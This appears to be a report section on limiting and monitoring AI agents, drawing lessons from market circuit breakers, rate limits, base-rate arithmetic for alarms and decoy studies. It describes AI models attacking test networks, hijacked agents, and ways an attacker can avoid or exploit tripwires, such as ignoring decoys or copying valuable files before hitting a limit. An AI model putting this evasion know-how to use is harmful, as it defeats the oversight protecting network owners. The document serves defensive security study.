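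Ordinary market records leave out the losers of these races, because a failed order doesn't change the list of offers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for nine weeks in the autumn of 2015, including the failed attempts. Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had an average of 537 races per day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A race was worth about £2 on average, but races made up 22% of the trading volume in these shares. Scaled up to the world's stock markets, the sums at stake came to about $5 billion a year, though this is a large extrapolation from one exchange.

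IEX, an American stock exchange, has a "speed bump" that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, at least 35 times the usual winning margin in London. The exchange's own computers aren't delayed, so they can update "pegged" orders, which automatically follow the best price in the market, before a fast trader can hit them at an old price. The speed bump doesn't change which trader reaches the exchange first, because the delay is the same for everyone. It also doesn't protect ordinary fixed-price orders, because requests to cancel them go through the same delay.

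Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together in an auction at a single price, rather than processing them one at a time. Orders in the same batch compete on price, regardless of which arrived first. With that interval, a trader who is 10 microseconds faster gains only if news comes in the last 10 microseconds before a batch closes, which happens about one time in 10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage, as batching would, could cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

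Batching removes the advantage of being slightly faster than another machine, but not the advantage machines have over people. No human trader could read the news and place an order within the same tenth of a second, so the interval would have to last seconds or even minutes for a person's order to join the same batch. A program that analyses the news better than its rivals would also keep its advantage.

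IEX's design is useful to security designers because its delay is one-sided. A bank that holds large transfers for a day has to process the owner's cancellation immediately. If cancelling also takes a day, a thief who acts first still gets the money.

American brokers with direct access to an exchange also have to limit what their customers can put at risk. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, requires them to have automatic checks that block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit before it reaches the market. The checks must also catch obvious errors, such as an absurd price or size. The limits don't slow trading until a customer reaches them, and they apply to the total value of orders, so a thousand small orders can use up the same allowance as one large one. The rule doesn't guarantee that a broker's checks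 work, and it already applied to Knight Capital when a faulty program ruined the firm in 2012.

### Limits on AI agents

Companies that sell access to AI models already limit how fast each customer can send requests. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company uses a token bucket with standard limits of 1,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the model and the customer's tier, though new customers may start lower. An agent that makes three requests a second, roughly the peak pace of the 2025 espionage campaign, makes 180 a minute, less than a fifth of the lowest standard limit. Such limits can protect Anthropic's computers from overload, but they would hardly slow a single attacking agent.

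The company also caps monthly spending, at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and customers can set lower caps. Access stops at the cap and normally returns on the first of the next month. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a similar monthly cap, which customers of the French AI company can set for each workspace. A spending cap works even if nobody is watching the agent. At Marcus Hutchins's estimate of $8,000 to $42,000 per success on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, a $500 cap would have stopped most attempts early, but $200,000 would have paid for at least four successes. A given cap also protects less as models get cheaper.

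Spending and the number of requests are poor measures of harm, however. An agent may need only a few cheap requests to write a script that can then copy a million records without using the model again. Anthropic's limit on how much text a customer can send doesn't count text that its system has recently processed and stored. A customer with a limit of two million tokens a minute could therefore send ten million if 80% of them were already stored. This makes sense for managing computing power, but storing a harmful instruction doesn't make it safer.

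A business that runs agents can add limits that are closer to the harm:

- An **action budget** is a fixed number of actions of one kind for a whole task, such as 20 emails and no payments. Unlike a token bucket it does not refill, so a patient agent gains nothing by waiting.
- **Scoped permissions** restrict what the agent can reach at all. An agent that only has to summarise invoices can have a login that reads one folder and expires after an hour.
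- A **delay on irreversible steps** holds a payment or a deletion for a set time, during which someone can cancel it. Deleted files might stay recoverable for 30 days, for example.

Of the three, only scoped permissions can rule out a particular harm completely, and they fit Hutchins's advice to put valuable things out of reach beforehand. But someone has to work out what access each task requires, and a very general assistant may need access to nearly everything. A delay helps when a single action does all the damage, which an ordinary rate limit can't prevent. It adds its full length to the time to harm, but the extra time is wasted if nobody looks at the waiting actions.

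All these limits inconvenience honest users. Moving 10,000 files takes almost a week at one file a minute. A token bucket also wastes capacity, because one user's unused allowance does not pass to anyone else. The defender's own agents may hit the same limits in an emergency, when they need to read thousands of records quickly. Users will press for exceptions, and each exception raises the limit on what an attacker could do.

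The virus throttle caused little disruption to ordinary computers because worms behaved so differently from them. The Nimda worm tried at least 100 new addresses a second, while a healthy machine rarely needed more than one. Overall activity doesn't separate honest AI agents from hijacked ones this clearly, since an honest coding agent may send requests just as fast. The difference is probably much larger for particular actions, such as exporting customer records, creating new accounts or logging in to machines for the first time. Most honest tasks need few of these actions, so a company can limit them tightly without slowing the rest of the agent's work.

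## Setting automatic halts: the record of financial markets

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988, and detailed records of prices and times show what happened when the breakers tripped. A breaker costs honest traders very little on most days but a great deal on a few.

### What the designer has to choose

An exchange that wants an automatic halt has to decide what to measure, what to compare it with, how large a change should count, how long to stop and how to start again. The choice of comparison affects which falls trigger a halt. If a share falls 1% every five minutes, a rule set to trip on a 5% move within five minutes will never do so, but a rule set to trip on a 7% fall from yesterday's close will do so within 40 minutes. A sudden 6% drop from yesterday's close would trip the five-minute rule but not the daily one.

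| Halt | What the exchange measures | Threshold | What stops, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide breaker | The S&P 500 against the previous day's close | 7%, 13% and 20% | All shares, for 15 minutes at 7% and at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |
| US price bands | One share against its average price over the past five minutes | Usually 5% or 10% | That share, for five minutes |
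| US futures pause, as of May 2010 | The next trade in the E-mini contract | A jump of more than 6 index points, then about 0.6% | That contract, for five seconds |
| South Korean breaker | The KOSPI against the previous day's close | 8% | All KOSPI shares, for 20 minutes |
| South Korean "sidecar" | KOSPI 200 futures | 5% for at least a minute | Program trading only, for five minutes |
| Chinese breaker of January 2016 | The CSI 300 against the previous day's close | 5% and 7% | All shares, for 15 minutes at 5% and for the rest of the day at 7% |

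The S&P 500, KOSPI and CSI 300 indexes track American, South Korean and Chinese share prices, respectively. Futures are contracts to trade at an agreed price on a later date, and the E-mini is the main S&P 500 futures contract. The price bands and the futures pause are inline checks, whereas the market-wide breakers respond to trades that have already happened.

### How the US levels came about

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%. A government commission partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy whose users had to keep selling index futures as prices fell. Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that later studies questioned how much this mattered. The commission's remedy survived anyway. It proposed a pause in trading to give people time to think calmly. Shares and futures would stop together, because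 traders who are shut out of one market move to the other.

The breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997, and few people thought the halt was warranted. Its threshold was a fall of 350 points in the Dow, which would have been more than 15% of the index just before the 1987 crash. After a decade of rising prices, it was only 4.54%, according to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed half an hour later. Prices then fell to the next threshold, 550 points, in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The market steadied the next morning.

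Regulators responded by switching to percentages and raising the first threshold to 10%. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 the Dow fell 9.2%, so the breaker did not trip, and this time most people thought it should have. Regulators then lowered the threshold, and since 2013 the levels have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The first two apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each level can trip only once a day. The economist Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, says regulators around the world have relied largely on "intuition and trial and error", as Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

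Even with a reasonable threshold, the measurement can be wrong. On 9 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 7% by about 9:10 a.m., before the market opened. The breaker did not trip until 9:34:13. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (Connault, 2020) traces the delay to shares that had not traded yet, for which the official index used the previous day's closing price. Three seconds after the opening, 169 of the 369 index members listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still had no new price. With current prices for every share, the breaker would have tripped at 9:30:01. A security system would make the same mistake if it assumed that every machine that had stopped reporting was healthy.

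### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about Greece's debts, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using both traders and programs that took account of price and time. This time it used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

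The 9% target was a kind of rate limit, but it allowed faster selling as trading volume rose. Nine percent of volume came to about 14,600 contracts between 2:35 and 2:40 and 22,300 in the next five minutes, based on volume figures that CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, published four days later in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). The exchange capped each order at 2,000 contracts, but the cap did not apply to the total, so a program could sell any amount by sending more orders.

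Much of the extra volume did not come from new buyers. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) used records that identify the account behind every trade. Sixteen high-frequency trading accounts made almost a third of the day's trades but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts between them. They bought from the big sellers at first, then sold too, and passed contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. In the 13 minutes of the fall, investors who were mainly selling that day sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while investors who were mainly buying took only about 50,000. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders did not start the crash but made it worse. CME Group, which earns money from their trading, suggested that they had helped to support prices.

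The E-mini fell from 1,127.75 to 1,062, and then to 1,056 within about a second. At 2:45:28 the next trade would have lowered the price another 6.5 points, more than the six-point limit, so trading paused automatically. For five seconds the exchange accepted, changed and cancelled orders but matched none. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, the price began to climb five seconds later, and by 3:06 it had recovered to 1,123.75.

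CME Group credited the pause with bringing in enough buyers to turn the market. The timing fits, since the lowest price came exactly when trading stopped. In the 23 minutes of recovery, the investors who were mainly buying bought more than 110,000 contracts. Per minute, they bought only about a quarter more than during the fall, while the main sellers sold roughly a fifth less. Prices had also fallen over 6% by the time trading stopped, and Kirilenko and colleagues think the low prices themselves attracted buyers. The pause probably helped, but we can't tell how much from one event.

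Even if the five-second pause helped, it gave trading programs time to send new orders but gave people hardly any time to find out why the market was falling. An advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Individual shares did much worse than the futures. Most fell less than 10% from their 2:40 price, but about one in seven fell further, and some sold for a penny. Sales at such prices were often to "stub quotes", absurdly low offers to buy that professional traders post only because the rules require them to quote a price. One suspected cause was a safeguard at the NYSE, which slowed trading in a share after a sharp move so that more orders could arrive, while other exchanges carried on at full speed. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010),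 by the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares, reports that some people thought the slowdown sent sell orders to exchanges with hardly any buyers. Others thought it gave buyers time to gather at the NYSE and absorb some of the selling.

CME Group took the first view and gave three examples, but its own timings support only two of them. The NYSE slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting firm, at 2:46:10, and the shares reached one cent elsewhere 104 seconds later. Procter & Gamble reached its low 83 seconds after the NYSE slowed it. But 3M had already hit its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed it, so the slowdown can't have caused that fall. Even in the other two cases, the order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the slowdowns caused the falls.

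Exchanges afterwards cancelled the most extreme trades, including those more than 60% away from earlier prices, but few other systems can undo so much of the damage.

### Halting one share at a time

The US market-wide breaker could not protect Accenture's shares, because it is triggered only by moves in the index. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved breakers for single shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that a 10% move within five minutes would stop trading in that share for five minutes on every US exchange. Applying the halt to every exchange removed the incentive to send an order to one that had not halted.

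These breakers still allowed the bad trade that tripped them. The SEC therefore approved a replacement in May 2012, "limit up-limit down", which its *Investor Bulletin* describes as preventing trades outside a set range. It works as follows:

1. The system averages the share's price over the past five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, usually 5% or 10% either way. If the average is $50 and the band is 5%, trades can take place only between $47.50 and $52.50.
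3. As the average moves, the band moves with it.
4. If the price presses against the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.
5. The exchange that lists the share collects orders and reopens trading with an auction at a single price.

A brief mistake, such as an order with a misplaced decimal point, can therefore pass without a halt. Prices can still adjust to a real change in value, but only in stages.

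### Reopening trouble in August 2015

The bands' hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy set off heavy selling around the world. US exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single one. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the pauses in these funds came after trading surged and the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell pulled back.

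The halts stopped many plainly mistaken trades, but problems arose when trading restarted. Market participants told the SEC that five minutes was too short for trading in the funds' underlying shares to settle down, so some funds reopened and halted again almost at once. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* reports that Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, said market makers (professional traders who post prices to buy and sell) often stayed out of the reopening auctions. They may have had good reason, since a fund is hard to price when some of the shares it holds have no reliable price. But an auction without them was more likely to produce a bad price, which could cause another halt.

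The rules also made it easier for a price to fall than to recover. The bands were twice as wide just after the opening as later. Suppose a fund worth $100 falls 20% in one step, to $80. If the band then narrows to 10%, the price can rise only to $88, then to $96.80, and needs a third step to get back to $100. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed most of the funds, also required the auction price to be within a "collar" around the last trade, so if that trade was far too low, the collar excluded the correct price.

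ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the halts had worked and blamed exchanges for reopening under different rules. It had an interest in defending the funds, but the traders' complaints about collars support its criticism of the reopening rules. The remedies in NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* included wider collars and automatic halt extensions, so that trading would not have to resume before an auction could produce a workable price.

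### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the breaker's first day of operation, the index hit both levels, reaching the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the trading day lasted half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

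The narrow gap between China's two levels seems particularly unwise. After an American halt at 7%, prices have to fall another six percentage points to reach the next level, which triggers only another 15-minute pause. After China's first halt, a further fall of two points would leave investors unable to sell until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the breaker failed to steady the market and delayed prices from adjusting to news. Chen also thinks the threshold was too tight, because Chinese shares normally move more than American ones.

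### The magnet effect

China's experience revived an old worry that a breaker can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, which pushes the price towards the threshold and leads others to rush to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. It can occur without anyone deliberately pushing prices to a limit for profit, as some traders do.

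Chen, Petukhov and Wang developed a mathematical model of the effect, which Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, published with Hao Xing as a fourth author. In the 2017 version, two investors trade one share during one day. The share makes a single payment at the end of the day, and news about its size arrives continuously. One investor judges the news correctly, while the other can become too pessimistic after bad news. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to

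(1 − *α*) × *S*₀

where *S*₀ is the opening price and *α* is the largest fall allowed, such as 0.07 for 7%.

Without a breaker, the price is an average of what the two investors think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth. The more optimistic investor borrows money to buy extra shares, which is tolerable as long as they can sell quickly when the news gets worse. When a breaker closes the market, the optimist can no longer sell, and a further fall in the share's value could leave them unable to repay the loan. The optimist therefore has to sell all the shares bought with borrowed money by the time the market closes. The price must drop until the pessimist is willing to buy them, even if the pessimist has very little of the total wealth.

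Suppose, for example, that the optimist values the share at $100 and the pessimist at $80. If the pessimist has a tenth of the wealth, the normal price is about $98, but it falls to $80 when the breaker closes the market, a drop of about $18. If the pessimist has half the wealth, the normal price is about $90, so the drop is only about $10. This explains the model's odd result that a breaker can increase volatility most when pessimists are few. Most of the selling can also happen before the price reaches the threshold, because the optimist can anticipate the halt and start selling earlier, which lowers the price and brings the halt closer.

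In the model, the breaker makes hardly any difference when the price is far from the threshold. As the price gets nearer, the breaker raises the chance that it will reach the threshold within a given time. This effect disappears when the price is so close that it would almost certainly have crossed the threshold anyway. A tighter threshold usually narrows the day's price range but makes prices fluctuate more within it. A regulator who looks only at the daily range could therefore think that the breaker had calmed the market.

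A designer who chooses a threshold using data from a time without a breaker may set it too tight. Such data leave out the selling that the breaker will cause, so the designer will underestimate how often it will trip.

The model's case against breakers is weaker than its account of the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues deliberately assume a market that works perfectly, so a halt can only make it worse. In other models, where some traders know more than others or can't tell who is still trading, a pause can help by spreading information. In Chen and colleagues' model, a halt also closes the market for the rest of the day, which traders would fear much more than a 15-minute halt.

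To test the predictions, the economists measured how far E-mini futures were from the nearest US threshold between 2013 and 2020. As the distance shrank, trading increased, further falls became more likely than rises, and prices became more volatile, with volatility rising faster near the threshold. These results fit the model, but a market that has just fallen 6% would probably be in a panic even without a breaker. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of price ceilings on single shares increased sixfold when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt, but only on one measure and for a small group of shares.

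Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found mixed evidence for this effect. Many early studies used daily prices, which can't show what traders did in the last minutes before a halt. Market-wide halts were also so rare that most researchers studied single shares or futures.

Some proposed remedies change what the exchange measures. In Lera, Sornette and Ulmann's model, presented in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (2019), halting on volatility rather than price weakens the magnet effect. Chen would like regulators to look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly, since a large fall may be a correct response to bad news. Another proposal, which Sifat and Mohamad trace to a 1992 paper by Madhavan, is to switch to periodic auctions instead of halting trading. Traders would then keep getting prices and would not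 have to fear being locked in for long.

### The four halts of March 2020

The US breaker tripped four times in ten days in March 2020, after tripping on only one day in the previous 32 years. Researchers drew very different conclusions from these halts.

A study for the stock exchanges' industry body, based on detailed records of trades and quotes, found that after trading resumed, prices on average steadied, selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper. Traders also tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, the opposite of the magnet effect. Exchanges operate the breakers and have an interest in a favourable result, but that doesn't make the finding wrong.

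*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more mixed effects. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading also increased, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The two studies can be reconciled, since a market can be volatile for a few minutes after reopening and calmer later.

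Kodres thought the magnet effect was at work because price falls seemed to speed up towards the threshold. Connault's data cast doubt on this for 9 March. The official index's fall grew from 3.6% to 7% in about four minutes, but the fund tracking the same shares was already below the threshold before the opening. Much of the apparent acceleration came from the index updating as more shares began to trade. A test for a magnet effect that morning therefore needs up-to-date prices.

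Later trading on those days doesn't settle the matter either. The NYSE reported that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the remaining session. On 16 March it stayed there until noon, then fell almost twice as far. The halts may have stopped a panic on the three calmer days, or a fall of about 7% may have been the right response to the news. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

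Nobody can observe what would have happened on 9 March without a breaker. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses the difference-in-differences method, which normally compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group. A market-wide halt affects every US share at once, so any comparison group has to differ in some other way, such as the day or the country. The halts also happen only after extreme falls, which often slow down by themselves. Even *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which looks at halts around the world in March 2020, covers only nine halts from six countries.

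### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea's exchange halted trading on 6 November 2026 for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). That is twice as many halts in about ten months as the United States had between 1988 and the end of March 2020, although the Korean threshold is slightly higher, at 8%. Worries about spending on AI were behind several of the falls. They also led to the year's eighth halt, in July, when investors sold shares in chip makers, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

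Ten halts in a year could mean that the threshold is too tight for such a volatile market, or that investors had good reason to panic each time. On 6 November, trading stopped at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening, following a bad night on Wall Street. Investors had already had hours to think about the news, so a 20-minute halt was unlikely to change many minds.

South Korea also has the milder "sidecar", which suspends only program trading, where computers send orders for many shares at once. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that the exchange used it on 23 November for the second session in a row. People could keep trading during the five-minute suspension. A sidecar should be less frightening than a full halt, because investors who badly need to sell still can. It also slows the market enough for people to take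 part.

### Would a timed pause work on AI agents?

Market halts are possible because every trade has to pass through an exchange's computers, and regulators can make all the exchanges stop together. A company that runs its own agents through one system has similar control over them. It could copy the sidecar by suspending the agents while its staff carry on working. But an agent with working passwords for several companies' services can move to wherever activity is still allowed, as sellers of Accenture shares may have done in 2010. Defenders cannot pause or rate-limit an agent on an attacker's private hardware. Instead, the owners of the systems it is trying to reach would all have to close them, and there may be many owners.

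Most trades can also wait. An investor who has to sell 15 minutes later may get a worse price but still has the shares, and exchanges can cancel the worst erroneous trades. Much of the work AI agents do can wait too, such as writing a report or testing a program. But an agent moving a database could leave it unusable if it stopped at the wrong moment, so engineers would have to decide in advance where it can stop safely.

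The biggest difference between halting a market and halting an AI agent is that outsiders have a reason to correct the market during the pause. When a share becomes too cheap, anyone who buys it can expect to profit, and a halt gives buyers time to act. Nobody profits in this way from correcting a hijacked agent. After five seconds it would resume with the same instructions, unless someone had used the time to cancel its passwords or examine what it was doing. A halt for a misbehaving agent should therefore last until a person or a trusted program has checked it, rather than end after a fixed time.

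A fixed pause could still be useful if many harmless agents overloaded a service by reacting to the same signal. Kodres gives a similar reason for keeping market breakers. Even if they don't change anyone's mind about prices, they let the systems that process trades catch up. The agents would need to restart gradually, or with fresh information, to avoid overloading the service again.

Attackers could also produce a similar magnet effect. An intruder who can see that an account is close to its limit has a strong reason to copy the most valuable files first. Exchanges publish their thresholds because investors need to plan around them, but a company can keep its exact threshold private. It can also put the most valuable files behind a separate, much lower limit.

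## Placing tripwires and choosing how sensitive to make them

A stock exchange always knows when its index has fallen 7%, but a company watching for intruders has no such number to rely on. It has to judge from signs that honest activity also produces, such as a login at an odd hour or a large download, and it will sometimes be wrong. How often it is wrong determines which responses it can reasonably automate.

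### Why most alarms are false

Suppose people and programs take a million harmless actions a day on a company's network, and attackers take ten harmful ones. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which sounds accurate. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine true ones. The chance that any one alarm is real comes from Bayes' theorem:

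*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. About one alarm in 112 (0.9%) comes from a harmful action. People tend to expect a figure closer to 90% because they forget how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

If every alarm locked an account, the company would wrongly lock one about every 86 seconds. Catching more of the harmful actions would hardly help, since catching all ten would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise that share to 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only nine in every million harmless actions.

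Axelsson did a similar calculation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for an office with a couple of dozen users. Its computers might write a million log records a day, about 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if the detector never missed an intrusion, with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson took research on operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false, though nobody had yet run such experiments on security staff. The same arithmetic applies to an AI monitor that reads every action an agent takes.

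The calculation treats each action separately, but alarms from a real attack often come from the same account. Suppose the company has 5,000 accounts and the day's 1,000 false alarms fall on them at random. Only about six honest accounts would get three or more, so acting only on an account's third alarm would avoid nearly all the mistakes. The real number would be higher, because one unusual but harmless program can set off many alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such *waiting-time policies* for companies that can't practically act on every signal but would get no benefit from a detector they ignored. However, waiting uses up part of the defender's response time, and an attacker may need only two actions.

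### How decoys avoid the problem

A decoy, also called a canary or honeypot, is a fake password, file or server that acts as a tripwire. Since nobody's work requires touching it, its false-positive rate is close to zero. Its detection rate may also be low, because an attacker can do a lot of harm without going near it. But even if a decoy catches only one of ten harmful actions each day, and an honest user stumbles on it once a month, it will raise about 30 real alarms for each false one.

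If a company faces one serious attack a year and someone accidentally touches a decoy once a month, only one decoy alarm in 13 would be real. The company could still act on every alarm, because isolating a machine for an hour 12 times a year would cause very little disruption. The number of false alarms therefore matters at least as much as the proportion of alarms that are false.

Setting up a decoy takes several steps:

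1. Choose a place that an attacker is likely to search, such as a settings file where programs often keep passwords.
2. Create bait that fits its surroundings but opens nothing. If each place has a different fake password, the alarm also shows where the intruder has been.
3. Find out which harmless programs might touch the bait, such as backup software and approved AI agents, and steer them away from it.
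4. Connect the alarm to a narrow response, such as cutting off the one account that used the bait. The system that does this has to check where the alarm came from, or anyone who can forge an alarm could cut off honest users.
5. Touch the decoy to test the whole chain, and repeat the test whenever the network changes.

The upkeep of decoys is easy to underestimate. Britain's NCSC spent a year testing decoys with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, the agency concluded that decoys can work, but badly configured ones may miss threats and give their owners a false sense of security.

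### Professional attackers facing decoys

The best evidence on human attackers comes from an experiment with more than 130 red-teamers, professionals who attack networks to test them. *The Tularosa Study*, which sets out the design, calls it the largest of its kind. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses results from 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For 60 participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would but resisted every attack. The researchers told some people in both groups that the network might contain deception, which created four conditions.

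All the participants who faced decoys set off an alarm before they reported breaking into a real machine. They reported 1.4 successful attacks on average, compared with 6.5 for participants who faced none. Six of them copied valuable files, compared with 13 of the others, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

A warning about deception didn't help people avoid the decoys. Warned participants set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for those who weren't warned, possibly because they went looking for the deception. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

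The detection rate was perfect largely because half the machines were decoys and sending any data to one set off an alarm, so anyone who scanned the whole network was certain to be caught. On a real network, harmless scanning software could set off the same alarm. An attempt to log in is stronger evidence of an attack, but only 22 of the 30 unwarned participants and 11 of the 30 warned ones tried to log in to a decoy. An alarm triggered only by login attempts would therefore have missed about a quarter of the unwarned attackers and nearly two thirds of the warned ones.

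The participants also risked nothing by being caught, and they had one day for work that more than half of them said usually takes a week or longer, so a criminal with more time and something to lose might be more careful.

### Decoys against AI agents

SANS, a security training organisation, expects decoys to work especially well on AI. It argues that a fast, indiscriminate agent will trip a decoy that a careful human would avoid. This is expert judgement rather than a test result, and it comes from a page that advertises SANS courses. But the team that dealt with the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents also said it should have had decoys in place.

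Tests by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, support the claim about speed. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar: AI Agents vs. Canaries*, reports 951 attacks by ten AI models on a test network in Amazon's cloud. The models took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access. In 95.9% of successful runs, a decoy alarm went off before the first critical action, by a median of eight minutes. A defender who takes eight minutes to respond would be too late about half the time. Tracebit puts the median time to first touching a decoy at under two minutes, compared with the human averages of 12 and 21 minutes, although the networks were very different.

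The only direct comparison of models with people used a kind of questionnaire. The security company Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises a study in which Prinos, Brush and Denton showed 21 models 174 samples of the information an attacker might collect, such as lists of files, and asked what they would attack. The models chose the bait 78.5% of the time, while 47 human red-teamers in an earlier study chose it 37% of the time. Recognising the bait made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in its reasoning 98% of the time and took the bait 73% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one only 10% of the time and took the bait 68% of the time.

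*Hacking the Hackers* goes too far in concluding that companies should make bait obvious and put it everywhere. A model loses nothing by choosing bait in the paper's questionnaire, but a real attacker who takes bait could lose access to the network. Suspicion did change models' behaviour in live attacks, where Tracebit found that telling agents there might be deception cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%.

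An agent with a clear goal can also be selective. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked a small AI model to export protected records from a test server that leaked a real key. In both runs with decoys, the model found the key, ignored every decoy and took the records in six requests. It had no reason to explore further once it had what it needed.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with another small model:

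| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which the server cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaks | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, no decoy | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the measurable prevention came from closing the leak. The fake key identified the attacker, which closing the leak could not do, and would have been useful if the agent had gone on to find another weakness. In a separate test, the server refused the attacker's request 303 milliseconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. These are small experiments by one independent researcher, with models far weaker than the best ones, and the agents in the 60 sessions were told where to look.

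Decoys can also slow an agent down. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, proposed traps that exploit language models' weaknesses, such as limited memory. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested nine such techniques, including fake documents and very slow services. With ordinary decoys alone, which raise alarms but block nothing, agents achieved at least one of their objectives in 70 of 71 runs. With all nine techniques added, they did so in 13 of 70. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of its ten runs, but it spent an average of 81 minutes on each instead of nine. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive.

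AI agents also weaken the assumption that no legitimate user will touch a decoy. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent doing legitimate work had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one, used that instead and lost its access. Tracebit reports that engineers' coding agents also read decoys, because they read everything they can reach. Its product now tells approved agents to avoid the decoys. This would be risky if an attacker could hijack one of those agents and learn where the decoys are.

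### Why many attempts don't guarantee detection

An attacker who takes many actions has many chances to make a mistake. If each action has a probability *p* of detection, and the detections are independent, the chance of escaping notice for *n* actions is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each action has a 1% chance of setting off a tripwire, an attacker has a 37% chance of getting through 100 actions unnoticed, but only a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. Even at 0.1% per action, the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion would have had about a 1 in 44 million chance of going unnoticed. Working faster doesn't improve the attacker's odds, because they depend on the number of actions rather than the time taken, but it does shorten the time between the first alarm and the damage.

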